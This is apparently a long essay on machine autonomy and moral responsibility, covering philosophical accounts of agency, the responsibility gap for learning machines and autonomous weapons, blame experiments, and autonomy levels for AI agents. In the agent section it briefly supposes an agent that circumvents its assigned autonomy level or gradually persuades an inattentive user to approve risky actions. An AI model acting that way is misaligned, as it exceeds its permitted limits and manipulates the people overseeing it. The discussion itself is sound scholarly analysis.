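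John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out a theory of moral responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted to the control of weapons. For an agent to be responsible for an action, the process behind it must respond to reasons and be the agent's own. The process is responsive enough if it lets the agent recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular and intelligible pattern, and if in at least one situation it would lead the agent to act on a good reason to do otherwise. A shoplifter who would put the coat back if she saw a guard, or if she learned that the shop assistant would lose his job over the theft, meets this condition even if she steals the coat today. The process becomes her own when she takes responsibility for it. To do so, she must see that her choices affect the world and accept that others may fairly blame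 her for them. She must hold these beliefs because of the evidence, so they would not count if a scientist had implanted them. Children usually acquire these beliefs from the way adults treat them.

The trading program responds to one kind of reason, since it would stop spoofing if spoofing lost money, but it would not stop because pensioners bore the losses. To meet both conditions, a machine would have to take account of such facts and have grounds for regarding itself as a fair target of blame.

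In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) reads these conditions as an account of autonomy and argues that no machine can properly satisfy them. Battaglia combines them with the work of Stephen Darwall and Robert Brandom, who hold that responsibility arises between people who make demands on each other and give reasons for their actions. On this view, a machine cannot recognise anyone as a moral equal or answer blame with remorse, so attempts to program ethics into machines produce only simulated morality.

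This argument is more persuasive about taking responsibility than about responding to reasons. A chatbot may refuse to help with a letter once the user reveals that it is meant to defraud a widow. It can also give a reason for refusing and change its answer when someone objects. Battaglia would reply that it does none of this through moral reflection or mutual understanding. That may be true, but then outward behaviour cannot show whether a machine is autonomous. Anyone who claims that no machine could ever qualify, however advanced, therefore has to explain what is missing and why nobody could build it.

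### Agents without minds

Wheeler starts from the more modest idea that a machine is autonomous to the extent that it controls itself or some part of its own activity. The machine need not control everything that affects it. For example, a good footballer can use the wind to bend a free kick into the goal without being able to control the wind.

Wheeler borrows three measures of such control from the philosopher Margaret Boden. The first is how far experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct the agent's behaviour. The second is how far those mechanisms arise within the system instead of being designed from outside. In a simulation by Craig Reynolds, for example, each virtual bird only matches its neighbours' speed and avoids getting too close to them or too far away, and the birds form a flock although no central program directs them. The third is how far the agent can examine and change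 its own mechanisms. The trading program would score well on experience and badly on self-examination.

Autonomy on this account is a matter of degree, but Wheeler does not think a high score is enough for full autonomy, which also requires a life-plan of one's own. He sees a possible route from a high score to full autonomy through Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities in the light of evidence. Some neuroscientists think the brain uses it to revise a person's values, and AI researchers have used it for years. Wheeler holds that, for now, a self-driving car has too little autonomy to be blameworthy. A law that used Boden's measures would face the same weighting problem as the ALFUS scores.

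*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets a less demanding standard for agency. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it changes its state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, here meaning only that it can change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer takes into account.

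They illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. It consisted of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in the game, with coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the right box. After a loss he removed the beads he had played, and after a draw or a win he added more of them. Over many games Menace stopped losing. Someone who watches a single game cannot see it learn, so at that level it is not an agent. It is an agent at the level of a whole tournament, where an observer can see its way of playing change. But a person who can look inside the boxes sees only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is again not an agent.

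The trading program is likewise an agent to a customer who sees only its trades, but arguably not to a developer who can inspect the code and every stored number. Floridi answers the charge of relativism by arguing that levels of abstraction can be compared and that some suit a given purpose better than others. A law would still have to specify a level, and if it used the customer's, a company could make its product count as an agent by keeping the code secret.

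### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no free will or mind. They can do so because they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and responsible only if it also had the intentions that make praise or blame appropriate. A rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good, although the dog was playing a game. Oedipus was the source of his father's death but did not know whom he was killing. By the same reasoning, the trading program is accountable for the spoofing, but nobody has to blame it. People can instead repair, disconnect or delete it.

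The dog is not accountable in the usual sense, because it cannot explain itself to anyone. The trading program is not either, because a market regulator cannot summon or fine it. Anyone who confuses the two senses of accountability may conclude that the fund need not answer for anything, since the program is already accountable.

This is why critics worry that the distinction helps designers shift blame. Floridi and Sanders invite the worry by counting it as an advantage that people can stop searching for a responsible individual whenever something evil happens. This could lead to what Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call agency laundering, in which people obscure their own responsibility by inserting a technology into their decisions. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* argues that this is a distinct moral wrong. A clear example would be a fund manager telling the regulator that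 "the algorithm did it".

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use the method of levels to argue against its inventors. They compare the user's view of a program with the designer's, in which a table controls what the program does. They hold that a program that cannot modify the table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Even if the program can rewrite the whole table, they hold that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility. That seems right, because the designer chooses to release such a program and can foresee that it may change for the worse, even without knowing how.

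Floridi and Sanders can fairly reply that their distinction does not shift responsibility to the machine. They call the program accountable because it cannot be responsible, so the people involved still bear whatever blame they deserve. Floridi also thinks that people who create artificial agents have a special responsibility for them. The reply is logically sound, but "accountable" and "responsible" are near-synonyms in ordinary speech, and a company under investigation has an incentive to blur them. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Johnson challenges the more basic assumption that the nature of a technology determines who is responsible for it. Societies can adopt, and have already adopted, practices that make people answer for machines they do not fully control.

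### A thermostat, a trading program and a company

The accounts give very different results for an ordinary thermostat, the learning trading program and a large company.

| Account | Thermostat | Trading program | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | No | No: it follows any rule it receives | Doubtful: its members can act from duty, but its charter sets its purpose |
| Frankfurt | No | No: it does not care which goal moves it | Arguably: its board can reject an aim it has been pursuing |
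| Fischer and Ravizza | No | No: it ignores moral reasons | Arguably: it can consider moral objections and accept blame |
| Wheeler | Hardly at all | Partly: experience shapes it, but it cannot examine itself | Largely |
| Floridi and Sanders | No: it only reacts | Yes, to observers who cannot see the code | Yes |

A modified thermostat could qualify as a moral agent under Floridi and Sanders's criteria. They imagine one in a hospital that monitors the patients as well as the temperature and can revise its own criteria for heating the room. They would call it morally good if it kept the patients' well-being within an agreed distance of the desired level. People have to agree on that distance, so somebody other than the machine must answer for the standard, even if the machine counts as a moral agent.

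Companies are the most interesting case because people already blame them. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that organised groups such as firms and states are agents in their own right, with beliefs, goals and the ability to act on them. He describes them as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

A simple vote shows how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose a ferry should sail only if the hull is sound, the crew is rested and the weather is safe, and the company's three managers vote on each condition. One thinks the hull is unsound, another thinks the crew is not rested and the third thinks the weather is unsafe. Each condition passes two to one, so the company decides to sail, even though every manager believes the ferry should stay in port. List cites formal results showing that a group that reasons consistently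 cannot always take its view on each question from its members' views on that question.

List's real case is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. The inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but in List's view the law held no one adequately responsible. He would have held the company itself responsible, and he argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that doing so supports corporate criminal liability. Holding a company responsible need not excuse the people in it. The three imaginary managers would still have to explain why they went along with a decision each of them thought unsafe, and whoever adopted the voting rule would have to explain that choice.

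### Responsibility without consciousness

List proposes three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, have access to the relevant information, and control what it does. A company can meet these conditions through its ethics committee, its reports and its chain of command. Responsibility does not require consciousness in his view, though he thinks an entity must be at least potentially conscious to matter morally for its own sake and have rights on that basis. An AI system could therefore be responsible in principle without feeling anything, but List does not claim that any existing system is responsible.

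Véliz disagrees in *Moral zombies*, arguing that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they lack sentience and so lack moral understanding. Véliz compares them to the zombies of philosophy, imaginary beings physically identical to people but with no inner experience. The argument has some appeal, because a being that had never suffered might use the word "cruel" correctly without grasping why cruelty matters.

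Companies are made up of conscious people, so they are not a counterexample to Véliz's argument. When a firm responds to a moral objection, someone who works there has usually understood it. List replies that the test is whether the organisation as a whole can respond to moral reasons, by whatever means. But a company's ability to do this depends on a human capacity that everyone already accepts, while the makers of an AI system would have to show that it had an equivalent.

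Suppose the ferry company replaced its staff with software one by one until no people were left, but its compliance department still considered moral objections and changed the sailings in response. On List's view, the company could be just as blameworthy after the last replacement as before the first, whereas on Véliz's view it would at some point have stopped being a fitting target of blame, though a court could still take its money. Philosophers are now discussing the intermediate stages. The programme of a July workshop, the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI can be blameworthy, and another in which Toni Erskine planned to distinguish the moral agency of people, institutions and machines to avoid misplaced responsibility.

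List also concludes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. For the trading program, having the fund take on full responsibility is clearly the more practical option. The fund has assets and a legal department, and it can be held responsible for every order without anyone having to find out whether the program understands fraud.

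### What this means for rules

If autonomy means self-government in Kant's, Frankfurt's or Fischer and Ravizza's sense, no ordinary machine has it, and responsibility never passes from people to the machine. This supports the UN group's principle that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. But a rule whose scope depended on such a definition would cover no machines, like the British promise on autonomous weapons. Legislators should also be careful about justifying human duties by claiming that machines can never govern themselves. A future machine might pass Frankfurt's test or meet List's conditions, and a company's lawyers might then argue that the duties had lapsed. A rule that the fund answers for its program's orders, whatever the program is, avoids that argument.

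On Floridi and Sanders's definition, many machines are already agents, but it is unclear what calling them accountable adds. The fund could already repair or delete its program without calling the program an agent, and regulators order faulty toasters off the market without deciding whether toasters are agents. Floridi and Sanders are right, though, that people can act against the source of a harm before they know who is to blame. A regulator could order the fund to switch off the program the day the spoofing was detected, then spend months investigating whether the managers had ever tested for it.

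## The responsibility gap argument

If ordinary machines do not govern themselves in the philosophers' sense, they are not to blame for harm they cause, and one would expect a person to be to blame instead. The responsibility gap argument holds that sometimes no person is to blame either, because the machine acted too independently for anyone to answer for what it did. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the argument and applied it to machines that learn. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) used it to argue against autonomous weapons.

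### Machines that learn

Matthias's argument has four steps.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. For some of the harm such a machine causes, therefore, nobody had enough control.
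4. Nobody is responsible for that harm.

With ordinary machines, Matthias says, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. No manual can fully describe what a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss a costly meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed such errors in advance, because the lift learns by making them.

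"Autonomy" here means acting without human intervention, together with the unpredictability that comes from learning. The lift does not need goals of its own.

Matthias treats moral responsibility and liability together, which makes his conclusion too broad. The keeper of a car in Germany is liable for a crash without having controlled anything, so a lack of control does not by itself prevent a court from awarding compensation. One of his examples, a program that detects lung cancer, also fits the argument badly. Its developers designed it to raise false alarms rather than miss tumours, so a healthy patient diagnosed with cancer is harmed by a trade-off that people chose, perhaps rightly, and can explain. Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. He sets this aside as a different point, but several of his critics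 start from it.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has identified them correctly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that killing them would frighten other enemy soldiers. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame.

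The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk when she sent the aircraft out, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons but fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. The officer's orders influence such a weapon's choice but do not determine it, so it would be unfair to punish her for that choice.

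The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if one could punish them, and Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. One could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would count as punishment only if the robot's suffering moved people as human suffering does. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots, which is to spare soldiers.

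Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. An army that kills without accepting responsibility treats its enemies "like vermin", and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would help only for a while, because the speed of battle would push armies to drop the requirement. It would not help at all if a pilot relied on an AI that had labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile.

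| Claim | What "autonomy" has to mean |
|---|---|
| Matthias: nobody could predict or control the machine | Acting without intervention on rules that change through learning |
| Sparrow: the programmers are not to blame | Making choices that reflect the machine's own experience as well as its program |
| Sparrow: the commander is not to blame | Choosing targets for reasons of its own, so that orders do not settle the choice |
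| Sparrow: the machine is not to blame | Full self-government, which the machine lacks |

### The charge of equivocation

Sparrow says that when an agent acts autonomously, its actions come from ends it has in some sense chosen, and nobody else can be responsible for them. This is plausible for an adult who governs herself, but such an adult can also appropriately be blamed for what she does. Critics therefore accuse Sparrow of using "autonomous" in two senses, because the weapon he describes is independent enough to relieve humans of responsibility but not self-governing enough to be blamed itself.

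Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, argues that there is no responsibility gap whether or not the weapon is a genuine decision-maker. If it is, it is responsible for its decisions and probably has rights or interests as well. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who designed, introduced and used it, as in any complicated joint undertaking. Robillard had already argued in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that the idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them is incoherent. He also worries that engineers who hear about a gap will take less care because they think they will not be held responsible.

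Sparrow's best defence is his own comparison with child soldiers. A nine-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions, and the man who sent her to fight does not control each shot. Yet she does not understand what she is doing well enough to deserve punishment. Robillard is therefore wrong to assume that every genuine decision-maker is responsible for its decisions. Sparrow expects future weapons, like child soldiers, to be more than tools but less than moral persons. On this reading, "autonomy" has one meaning, the capacity to act on ends of one's own, and it comes in degrees. A moderate degree is enough to end the commander's control, but blame requires a much higher degree.

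This answers the charge of equivocation, but the comparison weakens a different premise, that people are not to blame for what they cannot control. When a child soldier shoots a villager, most people blame the adult who gave her the rifle. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, using children under 15 in hostilities is itself a war crime. The adult's lack of control over the shot is part of what he did wrong, so it can hardly excuse him. Sparrow could reply that the adult is to blame for recruiting the child but not for the villager's death. The argument would then depend less on what autonomy means than on how far people are responsible for the results of risks they chose to take.

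The argument also applies to fewer weapons than people often assume. The radar-seeking Harpy meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon, but Sparrow would probably still compare it to long-range artillery and hold the officer who launched it responsible. A treaty that used the American definition and cited the responsibility gap as its reason would mostly cover weapons that, by his account, do not create one.

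### Blame for taking the risk

Suppose a commander sends a munition to spend an hour searching a valley for rocket launchers. It mistakes a fire engine with its ladder raised for a launcher and kills four firefighters. She did not choose the fire engine as a target and could not have called the munition back.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replies to Matthias and Sparrow that a commander who orders an autonomous munition into a valley controls the risk, and that this control matters even if she does not control what the munition hits. It might hit something if she gives the order and will hit nothing if she does not. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who straps two captives to a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, and nobody would excuse him for that reason. Unlike the killer, the commander may have good reasons, so she is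 not necessarily to blame. But others can demand that she justify the risk, as they can when the leader of a mountain rescue sends out rangers and one of them dies.

The drawback of this reply is that it makes the commander responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly, for the four deaths. If another commander launched an identical munition with the same care and hit a launcher, Himmelreich would have to say that the two are equally responsible. That seems right about how much blame each deserves, but it is harder to accept as an account of what the first commander owes the firefighters' families.

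Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a gap is possible only when everyone took due care. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the dangers is to blame if it injures bystanders, however unpredictable the vehicle is. So is anyone who ignores a known danger or intends the harm. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to specify when one arises despite due care.

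One candidate for a responsibility gap is a munition that passed every reasonable test and then failed in a way no one had foreseen. A critic could still say that it is careless to use an unpredictable system in a valley where people live, so somebody is to blame. If using it was reasonable, the deaths resemble an ordinary accident. Matthias accepts that such accidents also happen without learning machines. His example is a remotely controlled Mars rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears the cost.

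Königs also argues that any remaining gaps matter little. People who are careless can still face blame and punishment, so they have no new incentive to cause harm. An army can obey or break the usual rules of a just war, such as sparing civilians, whether or not somebody is to blame. If Sparrow is worried about disrespect, an army can express respect in other ways, such as a monument or a minute's silence. The point about incentives is convincing, but the monument is a poor answer to Sparrow, who said that relatives are owed an explanation. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That is mostly a dispute about the word “gap”, since Königs's definition doesn't require that anyone want somebody to blame.

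John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, as when two patients need the last ventilator. Letting a machine decide could spare a doctor the burden of choosing. But somebody still has to decide that the machine should favour, say, the younger patient, and that person has already made much of the tragic choice.

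### Control from a distance

Other critics accept that responsibility requires control but argue that this control can be indirect. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility between levels and limits what each level may do. A general who sets the rules for using the munition, an officer who picks the valley and a technician who loads the target profiles each control part of the outcome. No one of them controls all of it, just as no one person controls every part of a strike by human pilots.

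Wood (2026) argues that people can keep control of a weapon they can no longer reach if they set its limits beforehand. He gives the example of a smart thermostat that learns to keep an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. The thermostat adjusted itself in ways the owner could not fully follow, but the failure is the owner's, because he forgot about the colleague when he could still have changed the setting. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will in this way from systems to which a person hands over the decision.

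The distinction is useful, but which choices the limits settle determines whether a system extends the user's will. A one-hour time limit and a boundary around the valley reduce the damage the munition can do, but they do not help it tell a ladder from a launcher, the choice that killed the firefighters. Wood could reply that the commander should have chosen an area with no fire engines, but in a town that would often mean not using the weapon.

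Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that when a machine causes harm, either no one is to blame, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is whether people build machines with a morally acceptable level of risk. In *Artificial agents* (2024), Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe "control gaps", in which an agent has less control over what happens than it morally ought to have. This idea is more practical for a regulator because testing can reveal a control gap before the machine harms anyone.

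### More than one gap

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility". In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate four gaps, all of which the fire engine can illustrate. A culpability gap exists if nobody deserves blame for the deaths. A moral accountability gap exists if the people involved cannot explain to those affected what they did and why, and a public accountability gap exists if officials cannot explain it to citizens. An active responsibility gap exists beforehand if nobody sees it as their job to find out whether the munition confuses ladders with launchers.

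These gaps need different remedies. Records of how the munition matched its target would help with both kinds of accountability but might show that nobody was culpable. Giving a named engineer the duty to test for confusing objects would address active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject the views that the gap is intractable and that it is a false problem, and they doubt that a new law or technical tool would be enough on its own. They want organisations to design for meaningful human control, with its conditions of tracking and tracing.

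In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that the gap is a false problem because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. He is probably right that people will find ways to respond to harm by machines, but they could do so badly, for example by scapegoating the nearest operator, as Elish fears.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener claims that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible rather than too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener infers that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did everything right. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users might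 all meet this condition when a self-driving lorry kills someone.

Kiener describes something closer to accountability than to blame, because the driver has to explain himself but may turn out to be innocent. An abundance of responsibility in this sense is therefore compatible with a gap in blame. Five people might owe the child's parents an explanation even though none of them deserves blame. The practical danger is that each of them will refer the parents to the others.

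More recent work has continued to divide the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds cases in which there may be no operator to find because an AI agent's owner has died or hidden behind anonymous shell companies. Arguments that return responsibility to the user do not help in these cases, but a register of owners might.

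### One unforeseen strike in criminal law

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's culpability gap has a legal counterpart. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires more knowledge and intention than a duty to pay compensation. They warn that convicting people who lacked the necessary control would be unfair and difficult. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might fill the gap. The commander who launched the munition at the valley could escape liability under intent, recklessness and command responsibility, three of the obvious candidates.

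Intent is the hardest to prove. Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker intentionally directs the attack against them, but she was aiming at launchers. The statute also treats a person as intending a result if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. If tests had shown that the munition misidentified one fire engine in 500 as a launcher, she would have known of a risk, but not of anything close to a certainty.

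Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that reckless attacks on civilians could count as wilful. A court that followed this approach might convict the commander if she had read the test results and the valley contained a fire station. The International Criminal Court has generally read its own statute more strictly. Neither court could convict her of recklessness if the test results had contained no sign of the problem.

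Command responsibility looks more promising, but it requires a crime by a subordinate. Its appeal is that the Rome Statute applies it to military commanders who "should have known" about their forces' crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A munition has no criminal intent, and its commander cannot discipline it. The doctrine could apply to the commander's general if she launched the munition recklessly and he had ignored earlier reports about her. It would not turn her honest mistake or the machine's error into a crime.

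International criminal law therefore does not cover strikes that nobody foresaw, or usually even those that somebody carelessly failed to foresee. This is also true when people make all the decisions. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

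Autonomy makes more difference in Sparrow's own case. A pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers because prisoners are expensive has committed a war crime. If a machine does so for the same reason, and nobody could have expected it, no person has the intent that the crime requires. So some killings that would have been crimes could become accidents. The state can still owe compensation, since Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for the acts of its armed forces. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons, even without proof that anyone had criminal intent. That would compensate victims' families, but it would not satisfy people who think someone should go to prison.

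### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have tested whether people blame humans less as machines act more independently. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. One drove and the other could intervene, and the researchers varied which had which role. When the driver was on a safe course and the other wrongly intervened, participants put more blame on the one that intervened, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, because the driver erred and the other failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

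Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that regulators should not leave safety standards to juries. The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* is consistent with their result, since the jury blamed both Tesla and the driver, but blamed the driver more. It is only weak support, though, because it is a single verdict from a jury that heard weeks of evidence about a particular driver.

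How a machine is described also affects how much blame people assign to it. In *Attributing Blame to Robots* (2021), Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan had people read about a human and a robot failing at a joint task, then divide the blame among the human, the robot and the circumstances. The robot received almost as little blame as the circumstances when the text described it as non-autonomous, and almost as much as the human when the text described it as autonomous. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites Noh's evidence that ordinary people spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI.

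*Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could punish people whose decisions had harmed others. Decision-makers escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated the decision to a machine rather than to another person. The experiment lends some support to Robillard's worry about people who think that a machine relieves them of responsibility.

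None of these results shows who ought to be blamed. Participants who blame a robot might believe that it deserves blame, or might mean only that it caused the failure or that its manufacturer did a poor job. They may also understand "autonomous" as "skilled" or "in charge", while Sparrow means an agent with ends of its own. Even if everyone understood the question the same way, a majority can be wrong about blame, as people were when they put animals on trial in medieval Europe. The data from Awad's experiment cannot show whether the lighter blame for machines is a bias or a sound judgement that a person who sees a pedestrian has less excuse than a program that does not recognise one.

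Experiments on how people assign blame would count for more if Tigard is right that responsibility is a practice, because they help describe that practice. But people also criticise their own practices, and the findings can give them a reason to do so. If jurors blame a manufacturer less because its brochure calls the robot autonomous, a judge should warn them about the word, since printing it does not make the manufacturer less blameworthy.

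## Autonomy in AI agents

Companies also call AI agents autonomous, usually meaning that the software can do a whole job with little help. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels, each named after the user's role.

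Suppose a programmer uses an agent to fix a fault that makes an online shop charge customers twice when they press "pay" twice. The model, the tools and the request can be the same at every level of autonomy.

| Level | User's role | How they fix the double charge | How she can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the repair and does most of it. The agent completes a line or explains a function when she asks | She controls the whole job |
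| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work. The agent writes the tests while she changes the payment code | She can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes the repair, and asks her whether a customer may buy two identical gift cards within a minute | She can comment, request changes or pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent answers the gift-card question itself. It contacts her only for a password and for permission to put the repair live | She can approve or refuse |
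| 5 | Observer | The agent writes, tests and publishes the repair | She can read the log or switch the agent off |

For accountability, the most important change comes between Levels 3 and 4. Blocking any repeat payment would stop the double charges but also turn away people who want two gift cards. At Level 3 the programmer decides whether to do this and can explain her decision later, whereas at Level 4 she approves a finished repair and may never learn that there was a choice. Feng and colleagues accept that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are important enough to need approval.

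Their levels describe a whole job, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's describe a single decision, so a Level 4 agent would be at several levels on the older scale at once. It waits for approval before publishing the repair, which is level 5 on that scale, but makes dozens of smaller decisions without asking anyone.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, for instance by making a highly capable agent consult its user before each action. If they are right, a developer cannot justify leaving an agent unsupervised by saying that advanced models have to work that way.

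*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives some support to the view that an agent's autonomy depends on more than its capability. It reports the length of turns in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, where a turn is the time the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, without the jumps one would expect at each new model release if capability alone determined how long people let the agent run.

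Capability still limits which level developers can choose, since an agent that cannot plan is useless at Level 4. A very capable agent might also circumvent the level they chose. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

They would use the levels in "autonomy certificates", digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company would issue them. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent will not exceed a certain level, and the issuer would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. If the shop's agent gained a tool for editing the customer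 database, its developer would have to renew the certificate.

One advantage of certificates is that they would show how little separates some levels of autonomy. Under their safety policies, AI companies often assess whether a model can complete a dangerous task by itself, such as earning its own money. An agent that fails only because it needs one click from a user would be judged safer than an agent that needs none, though the two are about equally dangerous.

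Feng and colleagues' proposed test for an agent's level is less convincing. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as Level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs to do well, whereas a certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without help. An incompetent agent that never asks anyone and publishes broken payment code would fail the first round, and so avoid the Level 5 label that fits it best. An inspector should instead record which actions the agent takes without asking, whether or not they work.

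### One dimension among several

Other researchers treat autonomy as only part of what makes an agent risky. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe agency as a matter of degree, based on four characteristics. The programmer's agent has all four to some extent. She tells it to stop the double charges without specifying how (underspecification). It changes the live website without a person in between (directness of impact). It works towards a particular objective (goal-directedness), and its early steps depend on what it plans to do later (long-term planning). Only directness of impact corresponds to the absence of human intervention. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to stress that people do not fully control these systems, and add that a system's agency does not shift responsibility for harm away from people.

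Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also describe AI agents along four dimensions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, which they grade from 0 to 5 on a scale adapted from SAE International's levels of driving automation. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its surroundings. Goal complexity ranges from agents with a single direct aim to agents that generate their own goals. Generality is the range of things an agent can do.

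Their efficacy score combines the agent's impact with the kind of place it works in. An agent that can only observe scores 0. For the rest, the table they give amounts to a simple sum:

efficacy = impact (1 to 3) + environment (0 if simulated, 1 if people carry out the agent's suggestions, 2 if physical)

A robot that can turn one tap in a real house therefore scores 3, the same as a program that controls an entire simulated city. Few regulators would want the same duties for both. The environment categories also fit software agents badly. An agent that deletes a shop's real orders does not act in a simulation, through people or on a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scores heuristics and expect the weights to need adjustment.

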